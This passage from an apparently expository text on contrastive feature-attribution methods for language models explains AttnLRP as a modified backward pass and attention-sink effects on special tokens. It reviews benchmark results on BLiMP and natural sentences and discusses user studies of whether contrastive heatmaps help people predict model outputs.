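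### Getting the same scores from a modified backward pass

Ali and colleagues pointed out that their LRP rules are equivalent to ordinary gradient × input on a model in which some quantities are treated as constants, so the rules don't require special code for every type of layer. Arras and colleagues extended this result to AttnLRP and proved it for each rule.

A linear layer needs no change to the gradient computation, because multiplying the gradient by the input already gives LRP's proportional rule. Let g_j be the gradient of the logit difference with respect to output z_j, so that R_j = g_j z_j. By the chain rule, the gradient at input z_i is Σ_j w_ij g_j. Multiplying it by z_i and replacing g_j with R_j / z_j gives this rule.

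The other rules use a standard feature of machine-learning software, the detach operation. It leaves a number as it is in the forward pass but makes the backward pass treat it as a constant. To split a product equally, Arras and colleagues replace y = a × b with

ŷ = ½ab + [½ab], where the brackets mark the detached part

The value of ŷ is still ab, so the model's output doesn't change. Let g be the gradient at ŷ. Only the first half of ŷ passes a gradient back, so the gradient at a is ½bg. Gradient × input then gives a the relevance

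R_a = a × ½bg = ½(ab)g = ½R_y

and, by the same steps, R_b = ½R_y. Without the detached half, a and b would each get the whole of R_y. With it, the logit difference 3ab gives each cue 1.5 instead of 3, and the scores add up to 3.

| Operation | LRP | AttnLRP | Change for the backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | In proportion to contributions | Same | None |
| Activation function | All to its input | Same | Hold output ÷ input constant |
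| Normalization | Scale is a constant | Same | Detach the scale |
| Attention weight × value | All to the value | Half to each | LRP: detach the weight. AttnLRP: detach half the product |
| Softmax | No relevance arrives | Gradient × input, which loses some | None |
| Query × key | No relevance arrives | Half to each | AttnLRP: detach half the product |

After these changes, computing the attributions takes one forward pass and one backward pass from z_t − z_f. No step divides by a small number, so the code doesn't need the stabilizing constant that explicit LRP adds to its denominators. Arras and colleagues found that AttnLRP ran 1.5 to 2 times faster this way than with the toolbox Achtibat and colleagues released.

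The backward pass also gives a relevance score for every hidden state on the way to the input, and Tan and colleagues used these scores to build graphs of how errors arise. As with plain gradient × input, the contrastive map equals the target's map minus the foil's.

### Large scores on special tokens

Many models put a special marker at the beginning of every text, and decomposition methods often give it one of the highest scores. With ALTI-Logit, Arras and colleagues saw high scores in Llama-3.2-1B for both this marker and the subject that determined the verb. In the Everest example, LRP with constant attention weights focused strongly on the marker, while AttnLRP gave its highest score to the correct token in the text. But Tan and colleagues found that AttnLRP often assigned disproportionately large relevance to the marker and other special tokens in their Qwen3 and Olmo models.

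The usual explanation is the attention sink, the tendency of attention heads to put much of their weight on the first token whatever the text contains. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports that when the marker was swapped with the token in the 16th position, both the marker and the first position still drew heavy attention. In Llama-2-7b, the first position's sink score fell only from 0.93 to 0.92. Leaving the marker out therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the first ordinary word may become a sink and get a score that has little to do with its meaning.

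A high score for the marker gives little information about a particular prompt. In a model that reads from left to right, the first position cannot receive information from later ones, so its state should be almost the same for every text. *BOS Summary* (2026) confirms this for two models that process both images and text. The marker therefore works much like a bias. It can favour the target over the foil, so a contrast doesn't always cancel its score.

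Some of the attention the marker receives may also matter little to the output. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes switching off single attention heads in three models. In the deeper layers, switching off the heads that attended most to the marker tended to harm performance least.

Researchers usually leave the marker out of the heatmap. *ADAG* (2026), which traces the activity of individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct back to the input, excludes it because it received most of the attribution in later layers. Tan and colleagues show special tokens in grey and divide the other tokens' scores by the largest absolute score among them.

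Suppose the marker scores 4, "dog" 1 and "from" −0.5. Dividing by the marker's score gives "dog" 0.25 and "from" −0.125, which are almost invisible in a coloured sentence. Dividing by the score for "dog" instead leaves them at 1 and −0.5, which makes the pattern among the words clear. But "dog" then looks like the main reason for the preference, although it accounts for only 1 of the three scores' total of 4.5. Printing the marker's score and the total logit difference beside the heatmap prevents this mistake.

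## Checking the scores against known evidence

Different contrastive methods can attribute the same prediction to different words. In "A report about the Impressionists has", ALTI-Logit traced GPT-2 Small's preference for "has" over "have" to "report", but Ferrando and colleagues found that gradient norm, gradient × input and erasure disagreed with one another and that none of them identified "report". Minimal pairs can help judge between methods because we know from grammar which word should matter.

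### Sentence pairs and rules

BLiMP contains 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, and each set covers one grammatical pattern. Yin and Neubig (2022) chose 12 sets from five areas of grammar, although their full table of results lists only 11. The acceptable word is the target, the unacceptable word is the foil, and the model reads the text before them. For each area, they wrote a rule to find the input word that should decide between the two. The rules use software that parses sentences and links pronouns to the nouns they refer to.

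| Area of grammar | Input | Target / foil | Deciding word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun agreement | Katherine can't help | herself / himself | Katherine |
| Argument structure | Amanda was respected by some | waitresses / picture | respected |
| Determiner–noun agreement | Phillip was lifting this | mouse / mice | this |
| Negative polarity | Even these trucks have | often / ever | Even |
| Subject–verb agreement | A sketch of lights | doesn't / don't | sketch |

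Negative polarity concerns words such as "ever", which normally need a negative word like "not" before them.

### Measuring the match

The main measure is mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. We sort the input tokens by score, find the rank of the first token that belongs to the known evidence, and take 1 divided by that rank. If "Katherine" has the highest score, the sentence gets a value of 1. If it comes second, the value is ½, and if it comes fourth, ¼. MRR is the average of these values over all the sentences in a set.

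Short inputs produce a high MRR by luck. If one of n tokens is the evidence and the order is random, the expected value is

(1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n) / n

which is 0.52 for four tokens and 0.18 for twenty. In "Jeffrey hasn't criticized Donald", the subject is the only word before the verb, so every method gets a perfect score. Yin and Neubig therefore also scored the tokens with random numbers between 0 and 1. This random baseline ranged from 0.378 to 0.853 across their sets for GPT-2, so an MRR of 0.7 can be impressive in one set and worse than chance in another.

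Yin and Neubig also used two other measures. "Probes needed" is the number of tokens one must check, in order of score, to find the evidence. Some of their averages are below 1, so they evidently counted only the tokens ranked above the evidence. The dot product adds up the scores of the evidence tokens. Ferrando and colleagues later dropped both measures. Probes needed gives nearly the same information as MRR, and the dot product favours gradient norm, whose scores are never negative. On GPT-2, contrastive gradient norm had the highest dot product (0.50, against 0.27 for contrastive erasure), although Yin and Neubig found that contrastive erasure ranked the evidence higher.

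### What naming a foil changed

Yin and Neubig tested GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion. These are their average MRRs:

| Method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gradient × input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
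| Random scores | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The contrastive version did better in all six comparisons, but the gains were only 0.02 to 0.07. Ordinary gradient scores were no better than random numbers, and the best contrastive method on GPT-2 beat random numbers by only 0.07.

The averages combine large gains and large losses. On gender agreement in GPT-2, as in "herself" rather than "himself", naming the foil raised MRR from 0.478 to 0.809 for gradient norm, from 0.468 to 0.791 for gradient × input, and from 0.764 to 0.964 for erasure. Random scores got 0.718, so without the foil both gradient methods ranked the deciding word lower than random scoring did. On determiner–noun agreement, as in "this mouse", naming the foil made all three methods worse, and gradient × input fell from 0.983 to 0.603.

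The advantage of the contrastive methods also depended on whether GPT-2 preferred the acceptable word. When it did, all three beat their ordinary versions on all three measures, and MRR rose by 0.03 to 0.05. When it preferred the unacceptable word, the results were mixed, and MRR for erasure stayed at 0.55. This is unsurprising, because a model that writes "himself" after "Katherine" may have made little use of "Katherine". A method that gives the name a low score could then be describing the model correctly and still do worse on these measures.

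### Why distance matters

In "Phillip was lifting this", the word that decides between "mouse" and "mice" is "this", the last word of the input. Ordinary saliency tends to give the last word the most weight, as it did with "from" in the dog sentence, because that word strongly affects what kind of word can follow. "This" makes a noun likely, which raises the logits of both "mouse" and "mice". Ordinary gradient × input can therefore rank "this" first even if its score doesn't reflect that the word is singular. The contrastive score cancels the shared effect and leaves only the preference for a singular noun, which is smaller, so other words can outrank "this".

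The sets with an adjective before the noun make this easy to check. In "Tracy praises those lucky", the deciding word "those" is one step further back. Here are the MRRs of gradient × input on GPT-2 for all 11 sets, sorted by the average distance in tokens between the deciding word and the target:

| Set | Distance | Random | Ordinary | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun | 1.00 | 0.449 | 0.983 | 0.603 |
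| Determiner–noun, irregular nouns | 1.00 | 0.437 | 0.984 | 0.507 |
| Subject–verb, irregular nouns | 1.11 | 0.760 | 0.912 | 0.864 |
| Subject–verb, regular nouns | 1.13 | 0.853 | 0.944 | 0.889 |
| Determiner–adjective–noun | 2.05 | 0.406 | 0.354 | 0.482 |
| Determiner–adjective–noun, irregular nouns | 2.07 | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.448 |
| Pronoun, number | 2.90 | 0.741 | 0.497 | 0.860 |
| Pronoun, gender | 2.94 | 0.718 | 0.468 | 0.791 |
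| Negative polarity | 3.19 | 0.604 | 0.463 | 0.759 |
| Argument structure | 3.27 | 0.378 | 0.233 | 0.412 |
| Subject–verb with a distracting noun | 3.94 | 0.494 | 0.369 | 0.631 |

Adding one adjective cuts the ordinary score from 0.983 to 0.354, which is below chance. The ordinary method had been favoring the last position. In the seven sets where the deciding word is on average two or more tokens back, naming a foil raised MRR on GPT-2 for all three methods. In the four sets where it is usually the last word, naming a foil lowered MRR in 10 of 12 comparisons.

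Yin and Neubig correlated distance to the evidence with the gain from naming a foil. On GPT-2 the correlation was 0.84 for gradient × input, 0.73 for gradient norm and 0.62 for erasure. They concluded that contrastive explanations are better at capturing decisions that depend on distant context. For gradient × input, however, the table suggests that the correlation mostly reflects how badly ordinary scores do once the evidence is no longer the last word. The contrastive version beats random scores by 0.03 to 0.16 in every set, with no clear trend by distance, while the ordinary version ranges from 0.55 above random to 0.25 below it.

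GPT-Neo fits this pattern less well. The correlations were 0.56 for gradient × input, 0.41 for gradient norm and −0.51 for erasure, and none reaches the magnitude of about 0.6 needed for statistical significance with so few sets. Ordinary gradient × input did not favour the last word in GPT-Neo. Its MRR on the plain determiner–noun set was 0.380, against 0.461 for random scores. The contrast therefore had no such bias to remove, and naming a foil lowered the method's MRR in 8 of the 11 sets. With a foil, erasure's MRR on the same determiner–noun sentences rose from 0.543 to 0.811 in GPT-Neo but fell from 0.604 to 0.363 in GPT-2.

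### Longer sentences and other methods

Ferrando and colleagues reused the BLiMP test in 2023 to compare ALTI-Logit with the three older methods, all in their contrastive versions. They left out the two subject–verb sets without a distracting noun, where a quantifier often carries the same cue as the subject. They then added two harder tests. One consists of natural sentences with up to four distracting nouns, whose number is the opposite of the subject's. The other uses sentences like the one about Lee and Evelyn, in which the model has to supply the missing name and the known evidence is the earlier "Evelyn". Selected MRRs for GPT-2 Small show how much the ranking of methods varies:

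| Test | Distance | ALTI-Logit | Erasure | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun, gender | 3.2 | 0.964 | 0.959 | 0.793 | 0.791 | 0.699 |
| Determiner–noun | 1 | 0.646 | 0.350 | 0.363 | 0.387 | 0.459 |
| Negative polarity | 3.2 | 0.417 | 0.663 | 0.785 | 0.495 | 0.599 |
| Subject–verb with a distracting noun | 3.9 | 0.949 | 0.557 | 0.617 | 0.363 | 0.488 |
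| Natural sentences, one distractor | 8 | 0.641 | 0.389 | 0.432 | 0.298 | 0.333 |
| Natural sentences, four distractors | 16.4 | 0.566 | 0.371 | 0.433 | 0.222 | 0.249 |
| Missing name | 14.9 | 1.000 | 0.865 | 0.860 | 0.111 | 0.245 |

ALTI-Logit did best on most of these tests, and its lead was largest where the subject was separated from the verb. This is partly because it tracks how words mix between positions. A simpler version skips this step and gives the token at each position credit for everything that position adds. It scored 0.802 on the subject–verb set with a distracting noun, against 0.949 for the full method. But on the determiner–adjective–noun set the simpler version scored higher, at 0.951 against 0.807, so tracking the mixing can also spread credit away from the right word.

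Contrastive gradient × input did worse than random scores on six of the seven tests in this table. Its MRR of 0.111 on the missing name is equivalent to ranking the correct name ninth every time.

Ferrando and colleagues also ran the tests on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 that Yin and Neubig report using, but the scores don't always match. For number agreement between a pronoun and its noun, contrastive gradient × input scored 0.860 in the earlier study and 0.655 in the later one, while contrastive erasure scored 0.951 and 0.945. Random scores differed by only 0.03, so different sentences are unlikely to explain the gap for gradient × input. Given this discrepancy, small differences between methods in either study mean little.

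ALTI-Logit's scores are in logits, so Ferrando and colleagues could also measure how much the deciding words contributed. In GPT-2 XL, these words typically added less to the logit difference when the model preferred the unacceptable word. This supports the idea that the model normally relies on them and fails when their contribution is small.

### Natural sentences with a corrected answer key

The most careful version of the test is from Arras and colleagues (2025). They started with 29,985 sentences from Wikipedia. In each, one to four nouns came between the subject and a present-tense verb, and all of these nouns differed from the subject in number. They removed 46 sentences whose singular and plural verb forms were identical, 1,005 in which the parser found no ordinary subject for the verb, and 148 in which it did not recognize a present-tense verb. From the remaining 28,786, they dropped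 sentences whose verb forms took more than one token and those in which the whole input was evidence. This left 28,602 sentences for GPT-2 and 28,629 for Llama 3.

They checked the earlier benchmark and found an error. In the natural sentences, Ferrando and colleagues had marked the first subject as the evidence, even when it belonged to a different verb. In an invented example, "The guide says the keys to the cabinet are", this marks "guide", so a method that correctly ranks "keys" first gets a lower score. With the right subject marked, ALTI-Logit's MRR on GPT-2 Small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81, a larger gain than naming a foil typically gave in Yin and Neubig's averages.

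Every method in the new test explains the same quantity, the logit of the verb form the model preferred minus the logit of the other form. Arras and colleagues scored only the sentences in which the model preferred the correct form, which were 92% to 97% of the total. These are the MRRs for five of their six models:

| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
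| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP | 0.637 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Gradient norm | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient × input | 0.316 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

A weak attribution method still performs poorly when given a foil. Contrastive gradient × input had an MRR of 0.353 on GPT-2 Small, slightly below random scores, and 0.407 on Llama-3.2-1B, not far above them. AttnLRP reached 0.814 on the same model for the same logit difference. AttnLRP is gradient × input with a few changes to the backward pass, so those changes doubled the MRR.

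No method was best on every model. ALTI-Logit did best on both GPT-2 models and AttnLRP on both Llama models, while on BERT base the simple gradient norm was slightly ahead of AttnLRP. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results differ between model families, whose components are very similar. The best method for an older model may therefore not be the best for a new one, so it is better to run this test on the new model first.

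Their other measures capture things that MRR misses, such as the share of all positive relevance that falls on the subject. For AttnLRP on Llama-3.2-1B, this share was 0.387, so more than 60% of the evidence for the chosen verb form lay on other tokens, even though the subject was among the top two in 88% of sentences. Much of the heatmap therefore can't be checked against the agreement rule.

Another measure counts a token as correct if it is in the subject and has a positive score, or if it is outside the subject and has a score of zero or less. Gradient × input came first on this measure for every model, with values between 0.497 and 0.608, but random scores get about 0.5. All the better methods fell below 0.5. Good explanations apparently give small positive scores to many words outside the subject, so the measure penalizes methods for something that isn't a fault. Gradient norm has no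 negative scores, so its value was necessarily almost exactly the share of tokens that belong to the subject.

These two later studies report only contrastive scores, so they show which methods work best for a given foil. The evidence that using a foil helps comes from Yin and Neubig's comparison, which found small average gains.

### When the rule marks the wrong word

All of these tests assume that the model uses the word that the grammar rule marks. Quantifiers, which led Ferrando and colleagues to drop two sets, can break this assumption, and so can determiners. *Beyond Patching* (2026), a study of which parts of a model handle such tasks, builds its prompts from BLiMP-style pairs such as "These students who loved the Borgias" and "This student who loved the Borgias". The determiner and the noun change together, so we can't tell from the difference in the model's behaviour which one it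 used. If the model relied on "these", a faithful method would rank that word first, and the test would count this as a mistake.

The negative polarity rule looks doubtful for a different reason. It marks "even" in "Even these trucks have often slowed" as the word that makes "often" acceptable and "ever" unacceptable. But "These trucks have ever slowed" is just as bad without "even". "Ever" is unacceptable because the sentence lacks a word like "not", and no saliency method can highlight a missing word. ALTI-Logit's MRR of 0.417 on this set, well below the 0.599 for random scores, may reflect problems with the rule more than with the method.

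Arras and colleagues' natural sentences are a safer test. All the nouns between the subject and the verb have the opposite number from the subject, so a model that copied the number of the nearest noun would get nearly every sentence wrong. GPT-2 Small got 91.9% right and Llama-3.2-1B got 95.4%, so they must have used the subject or a related cue, such as its determiner. Parser errors add some noise, but the same noise affects every method.

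Even if the rule were perfect, comparing an explanation with it would measure how well the explanation agrees with a linguist, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. That agreement is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that we have other reasons to think the model follows the rule. We also learn little from it about sentences in which grammar doesn't settle the choice, such as one where the model chooses between "barking" and "crying".

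### Removing tokens instead

One test that doesn't need a rule is to remove tokens and check whether the logit difference changes as much as the scores predict. Nguyen's general requirement is that such tests change only the tokens the explanation covers, hold everything else fixed, and measure the change in the same score the explanation divided up.

The toy model shows why the last condition matters for a contrastive score. With "crying" as the foil, "stop" scores 0 and "dog" scores 3. Blanking out "stop" gives "barking" a logit of 6, "walking" 6 and "crying" 3. The logit difference between "barking" and "crying" is still 3, as the score of 0 predicted. But the probability of "barking" falls from 0.844 to 0.488, because "walking" now has the same logit. Blanking out "dog" reduces the logit difference to 0 and the probability of "barking" to 0.468. A test based only on the target's probability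 would rate the two words about equally important and penalize a correct explanation.

Blanking out tokens one at a time and measuring the change in the model's preference is a useful check on gradient and decomposition scores, but not on contrastive erasure scores computed the same way, because those scores are the measured change. Removing single tokens would still miss redundant cues, so a thorough test would also remove the highest-scoring tokens together.

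Direct tests of this kind on contrastive scores are scarce, though some recent work comes close. The check in *Every Component Is a Lookup* zeroes tokens in order of their scores but measures the target's probability, with no foil. Tan and colleagues masked high-scoring tokens in real errors until the model stopped choosing the wrong token. This shows whether the prediction changed, but not how much the logit difference changed.

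Evidence from other scores suggests that a contrastive method could pass a check on the top few tokens but do poorly on the rest. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares integrated-gradients scores with the effects of ablating tokens in Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. In ten randomly chosen responses, the correlation was lower when the comparison covered every token, possibly because most tokens have scores near zero, where noise has more influence. Scores that add up to the right total don't avoid this problem. Nguyen found that having this property doesn't always match success on removal tests.

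A large contribution can also come from something that isn't specific to the choice. *Every Component Is a Lookup* traces predictions back through the parts of GPT-2 Small on the missing-name task, and then on matched prompts from which the task has been removed. Components in layers 2 to 6 that earlier causal experiments had linked to the task appeared in the traced paths 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the matched prompts. Components in the first layer received high credit on both kinds of prompt, much as a bias term would. Input tokens could be checked the same way, by computing the heatmap for a sentence and for a matched one in which the deciding word is neutral, such as "The sheep" in place of "The keys". A token that scores equally high in both did not decide between "are" and "is", and the marker at the start of the text is probably one such token.

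## Whether contrastive explanations help people

A heatmap can mark the right word and still not help the person reading it. Yin and Neubig therefore also measured simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output when given an explanation. The test compares each prediction with the model's actual choice, so it needs no grammatical rule and also works for sentences in which grammar allows both words.

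### Guessing which word GPT-2 preferred

Yin and Neubig recruited ten graduate students in machine learning. On each screen, a student saw the text GPT-2 had read, two candidates for the next word and, in most cases, a heatmap. The student guessed which word GPT-2 had preferred, then said whether the explanation had been useful. The sample screen in the paper shows the word "Correct!", so the students apparently learned during the study whether their guesses were right.

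The student had to infer GPT-2's choice from the heatmap, which didn't show the chosen word. Suppose the text is "Katherine can't help" and the candidates are "herself" and "himself". If "Katherine" is red, meaning that it raised the score of the chosen word, GPT-2 probably chose "herself". If only "help" is red, the student can't tell from the heatmap which word GPT-2 chose.

Each student worked on ten of the 20 word pairs and judged 40 sentences in a row for each pair, which gave 4,000 judgments in total. For each pair, the student saw either no explanation or one of four kinds of heatmap, chosen at random. The researchers balanced the sentences so that GPT-2 had chosen the true next word in exactly half of them, so a student who always picked the true word would have scored 50%.

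These are the percentages of correct guesses, with 800 judgments in each row:

| Explanation | All sentences | GPT-2 was right | GPT-2 was wrong | Students found it useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38 | 74.50 | 48.25 | – |
| Gradient × input, ordinary | 64.00 | 78.25 | 49.75 | 62.12 |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.62 | 79.00 | 52.25 | 63.88 |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.12 | 79.00 | 47.25 | 46.50 |
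| Erasure, contrastive | 64.62 | 77.00 | 52.25 | 64.88 |

The students guessed right more often with every kind of heatmap than with none, and more often with the contrastive version than the ordinary one for both methods. But the differences were small. With contrastive gradient × input, they got 525 of 800 guesses right, compared with 512 with the ordinary version and 491 with no explanation.

When GPT-2 was wrong, the students' accuracy was close to chance, whatever they were shown. With contrastive heatmaps it was 52.25%, four percentage points higher than with no explanation. This is disappointing because people most need an explanation when a model makes a mistake.

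The students made most of their mistakes on sentences where nothing in the text made one word more likely than the other. The three hardest pairs were "son" and "brother", "fast" and "super", and "black" and "green", and the words in each pair are often interchangeable. A heatmap can't help much with these sentences because they contain little evidence to highlight. A fairer test might leave them out, although they are also where readers have the least idea why the model made its choice.

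### How solid the gain is

Yin and Neubig fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that accounts for differences in students' guessing ability and in the difficulty of the pairs. The estimated gain in accuracy from naming a foil was 1.5 points, with a p-value of 0.050, right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The p-value of 0.050 also looks too small. If we treat the 3,200 judgments made with a heatmap as independent, the difference between contrastive and ordinary heatmaps has a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is larger than the gain. A p-value of 0.050 would need a standard error below 0.8. Accounting for differences between students and between word pairs could lower it that far only if those differences explained roughly four fifths of the variation in right and wrong answers, which is hard to believe when most people score between 50% and 80%. In a simple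 comparison, reliably detecting a true gain of 1.5 points would take about 16,000 judgments for each kind of heatmap, and the study had 1,600.

The mixed-effects model's estimates for the two halves of the data are odd too. Naming a foil raised accuracy by 2.6 points when GPT-2 was right (p = 0.005) and lowered it by 1.0 point when GPT-2 was wrong (p = 0.460). The averages in the table above show the opposite. Across the two methods, the contrastive heatmaps did 0.6 points worse when GPT-2 was right and 3.75 points better when it was wrong. The two estimates also don't fit the overall figure of 1.5, since each half has the same number of sentences and 2.6 and −1.0 average to 0.8. The raw differences do average to about 1.6. The same numbers appear in Yin and Neubig's preprint and in the published conference paper, so it is safest to ignore the two separate estimates.

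Naming a foil changed the students' opinions of the explanations more than it changed their accuracy. The mixed-effects model estimated that it made them 6.3 points more likely to call an explanation useful (p < 0.001). Nearly all of this increase came from erasure, where the share of explanations they called useful rose from 46.50% to 64.88%, while for gradient × input it rose by less than two points. Contrastive erasure improved accuracy by only 1.5 points over ordinary erasure.

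Students guessed more accurately when they found the heatmap useful. With contrastive erasure, they were right 70.52% of the time when they found it useful and 53.74% when they did not. With ordinary erasure, the figures were 65.86% and 60.75%. This suggests that students can tell a good contrastive heatmap from a bad one, but they may also have called a heatmap useful because the sentence was easy.

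### Do people explain contrastively?

A common argument for contrastive explanations is that they resemble the explanations people give each other. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues tested this in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023), noting that nobody had done so before. They used four English text-classification datasets: two of positive and negative opinions, one of short biographies of people in five medical occupations, and one of encyclopedia articles about eight classes of animals. They trained nine classifiers (RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 in three sizes each) and computed ordinary and contrastive scores with LRP, gradient × input and gradient norm.

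For 100 of the biographies, they also asked people to highlight the words that explained the occupation. In one version of the task, annotators highlighted the words that explained why the person was described as, for example, a surgeon, and in the other, why the person was described as a surgeon rather than a dentist. Three people annotated each biography in each version.

People marked an average of eight words when asked the plain question and four when the question named a foil. In one surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" and "Otolaryngology" for the plain question but not for the contrastive one. A medical degree is a good reason to call someone a surgeon, but it doesn't distinguish surgeons from physicians.

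The instructions may have caused part of this difference. Eberle and colleagues told people in both versions to mark all the words that answered the question, but in the contrastive version they added that people should mark only words for the given occupation and none for the foil. They also used a pilot to drop annotators who agreed too little with the others, but only for the contrastive question.

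Even so, the two sets of highlights agreed about as well as two people answering the same question. Eberle and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between the two versions of the question ranged from 0.4 for the hardest occupation to 0.73 for the easiest. They conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively, and that a foil makes them choose more carefully from mostly the same words.

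Kappa is a blunt measure of this, though. If one group marks eight words in a 60-word biography and the other marks only four of those eight, half the explanation is gone, but kappa is still 0.63. People who answered the same question often agreed no better than this, so a real narrowing of the explanation would be hard to detect with kappa.

The instructions listed all five occupations, so people could also easily have read the plain question, "Why is this person a dentist?", as "Why a dentist and not one of the other four?" The experiment can't rule this out, but it shows that naming one particular foil changes the answer less than one might expect.

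Eberle and colleagues then compared the words people highlighted with each model's highest-scoring words, taking as many words from the model as people had marked, and measured agreement with kappa. Using contrastive instead of ordinary scores changed kappa by at most 0.06, whichever question people had answered. But this method makes the model's explanation exactly as long as the human one, so if a foil mainly makes an explanation shorter, the comparison misses most of the foil's effect. Eberle and colleagues acknowledge that the method loses information.

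An explanation that agrees more with people is not always better. Nobody highlighted gendered words, but the models relied on them, especially in biographies of nurses and surgeons. In the data, 91% of the nurses are women and 85% of the surgeons are men. GPT-2 agreed least with people, possibly because it used gendered words most. A faithful explanation of GPT-2 should include those words, and so disagree with people.

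### Why a foil changes little when there are few classes

On the two sentiment datasets, the contrastive and ordinary heatmaps of a RoBERTa model were almost identical, with an agreement of 0.99. Eberle and colleagues suggest this is because, with only two classes, LRP already computes the evidence for one class against the other.

The way classifiers learn makes this plausible for other methods as well. In each training step, the standard loss pushes the logit of class k by an amount proportional to p_k − y_k, where p_k is the probability that the model gave the class, and y_k is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The probabilities add up to 1, and so do the y values, so the pushes add up to zero. If the last layer's weights start close to zero, the logits will therefore roughly add up to zero after training. With two classes, this means that z_f ≈ −z_t, and so

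z_t − z_f ≈ 2z_t

With two classes, the contrastive scores are about twice the ordinary scores, and the words keep the same order. With more classes, the ordinary logit is roughly the same as the centred logit, which averages the contrasts with every class. With five occupations, that average includes only four rivals, so the foil contributes a sizeable part of it.

An invented example shows what a foil adds to an ordinary explanation. Suppose "medical degree" adds 1 to the logits of "surgeon" and "physician" and subtracts ⅔ from the logit of each of the other three occupations. Its ordinary score for "surgeon" is 1. Its contrastive score is 0 against "physician" and 1⅔ against "nurse". The ordinary score is fairly close to the contrastive score for most foils and is badly wrong only for "physician", which the same evidence supports.

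On the biographies, the correlation between ordinary and contrastive scores was indeed high for the models with a classification layer:

| Model | Biographies: small, base, large | Animals: small, base, large |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.90, 0.88, 0.93 | 0.97, 0.99, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.76, 0.74, 0.78 | 0.72, 0.70, 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38, 0.48, 0.62 | 0.68, 0.79, 0.54 |

T5 is different because it writes its answer as text. Its ordinary score is the logit of a word such as "nurse" in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so the heatmap includes everything that makes the model write any occupation. A foil such as "physician" shares that evidence and cancels it, just as "crying" cancels the contribution of "from" in the dog sentence. That probably explains most of the gap on the biographies. The pattern is not entirely consistent, since T5 overlaps with GPT-2 on the animals.

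The foil also matters more when it was close to being the model's prediction. Eberle and colleagues found that contrastive and non-contrastive explanations were more alike when the gap between the two likeliest classes was large, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.73 for RoBERTa. This makes sense because a close runner-up usually shares much of the winner's evidence, so subtracting the runner-up's evidence removes much of the winner's.

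Eberle and colleagues still expect contrastive explanations to be useful for text generation, where there are many more alternatives and some are very similar. They say that classification with hundreds of similar labels might also give different results, because their own labels, such as dentist and psychologist, are easy to tell apart. The T5 results support this expectation only by showing that contrastive heatmaps differ from non-contrastive ones. Eberle and colleagues did not show any heatmaps to people, so they can't say whether the contrastive ones are better.

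Eberle and colleagues' results are compatible with Yin and Neubig's, because Eberle and colleagues studied the explanations people write, while Yin and Neubig studied the explanations people read. Someone who marks eight words to explain a choice may still prefer to be shown only the four that matter. Eberle and colleagues' results do weaken the argument that contrastive explanations are better because they come naturally to people. The argument that a foil removes irrelevant evidence doesn't depend on contrastive explanations being natural, but the only direct evidence that this removal helps readers of a language model's heatmaps is a gain of 1.5 points among ten students.

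### Later studies with people

No one appears to have repeated Yin and Neubig's test with more people or a newer model. More recent user studies compare contrastive and ordinary explanations of other systems, and they measure learning, trust and preference instead of simulatability.

The largest study is *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), in which 628 people chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and inactive, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. A simulated AI recommends pilates. The ordinary explanation lists everything that makes pilates suitable. The contrastive explanation is that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

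Buçinca and colleagues took the foil from a model trained to predict what ordinary people would choose. With a separate linear scoring model, they subtracted the foil's contribution on each dimension, such as intensity or flexibility, from that of the recommended exercise. The same subtraction gives contrastive scores in the additive toy model. GPT-4 then put the result into sentences.

Participants did five exercises alone, 14 with one of the explanations or with no AI, and then five more alone. These are the average scores, adjusted for how well people did at the start:

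| Condition | Accuracy alone afterwards |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.32 |
| Ordinary explanation | 0.39 |
| Contrastive, random foil | 0.41 |
| Contrastive, the participant's own first choice as foil | 0.43 |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 0.47 |

The gain from 0.39 to 0.47 was statistically significant (p = 0.02). The difference between a predicted and a random foil was not quite significant (p = 0.09), perhaps because even a random exercise usually suited the character in some way. While people had the AI's help, they were no more accurate with contrastive explanations (0.56) than with ordinary ones (0.58). They followed bad advice 58% of the time with either kind.

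That last result may come from the study's design. Whenever the simulated AI was wrong, the foil was wrong too, so the explanation compared two wrong answers. Buçinca and colleagues mention an earlier study of fact-checking with language models in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw the evidence for and against a claim. A wrong foil can therefore make a wrong answer look good by comparison, and a heatmap contrasting two wrong tokens could do the same.

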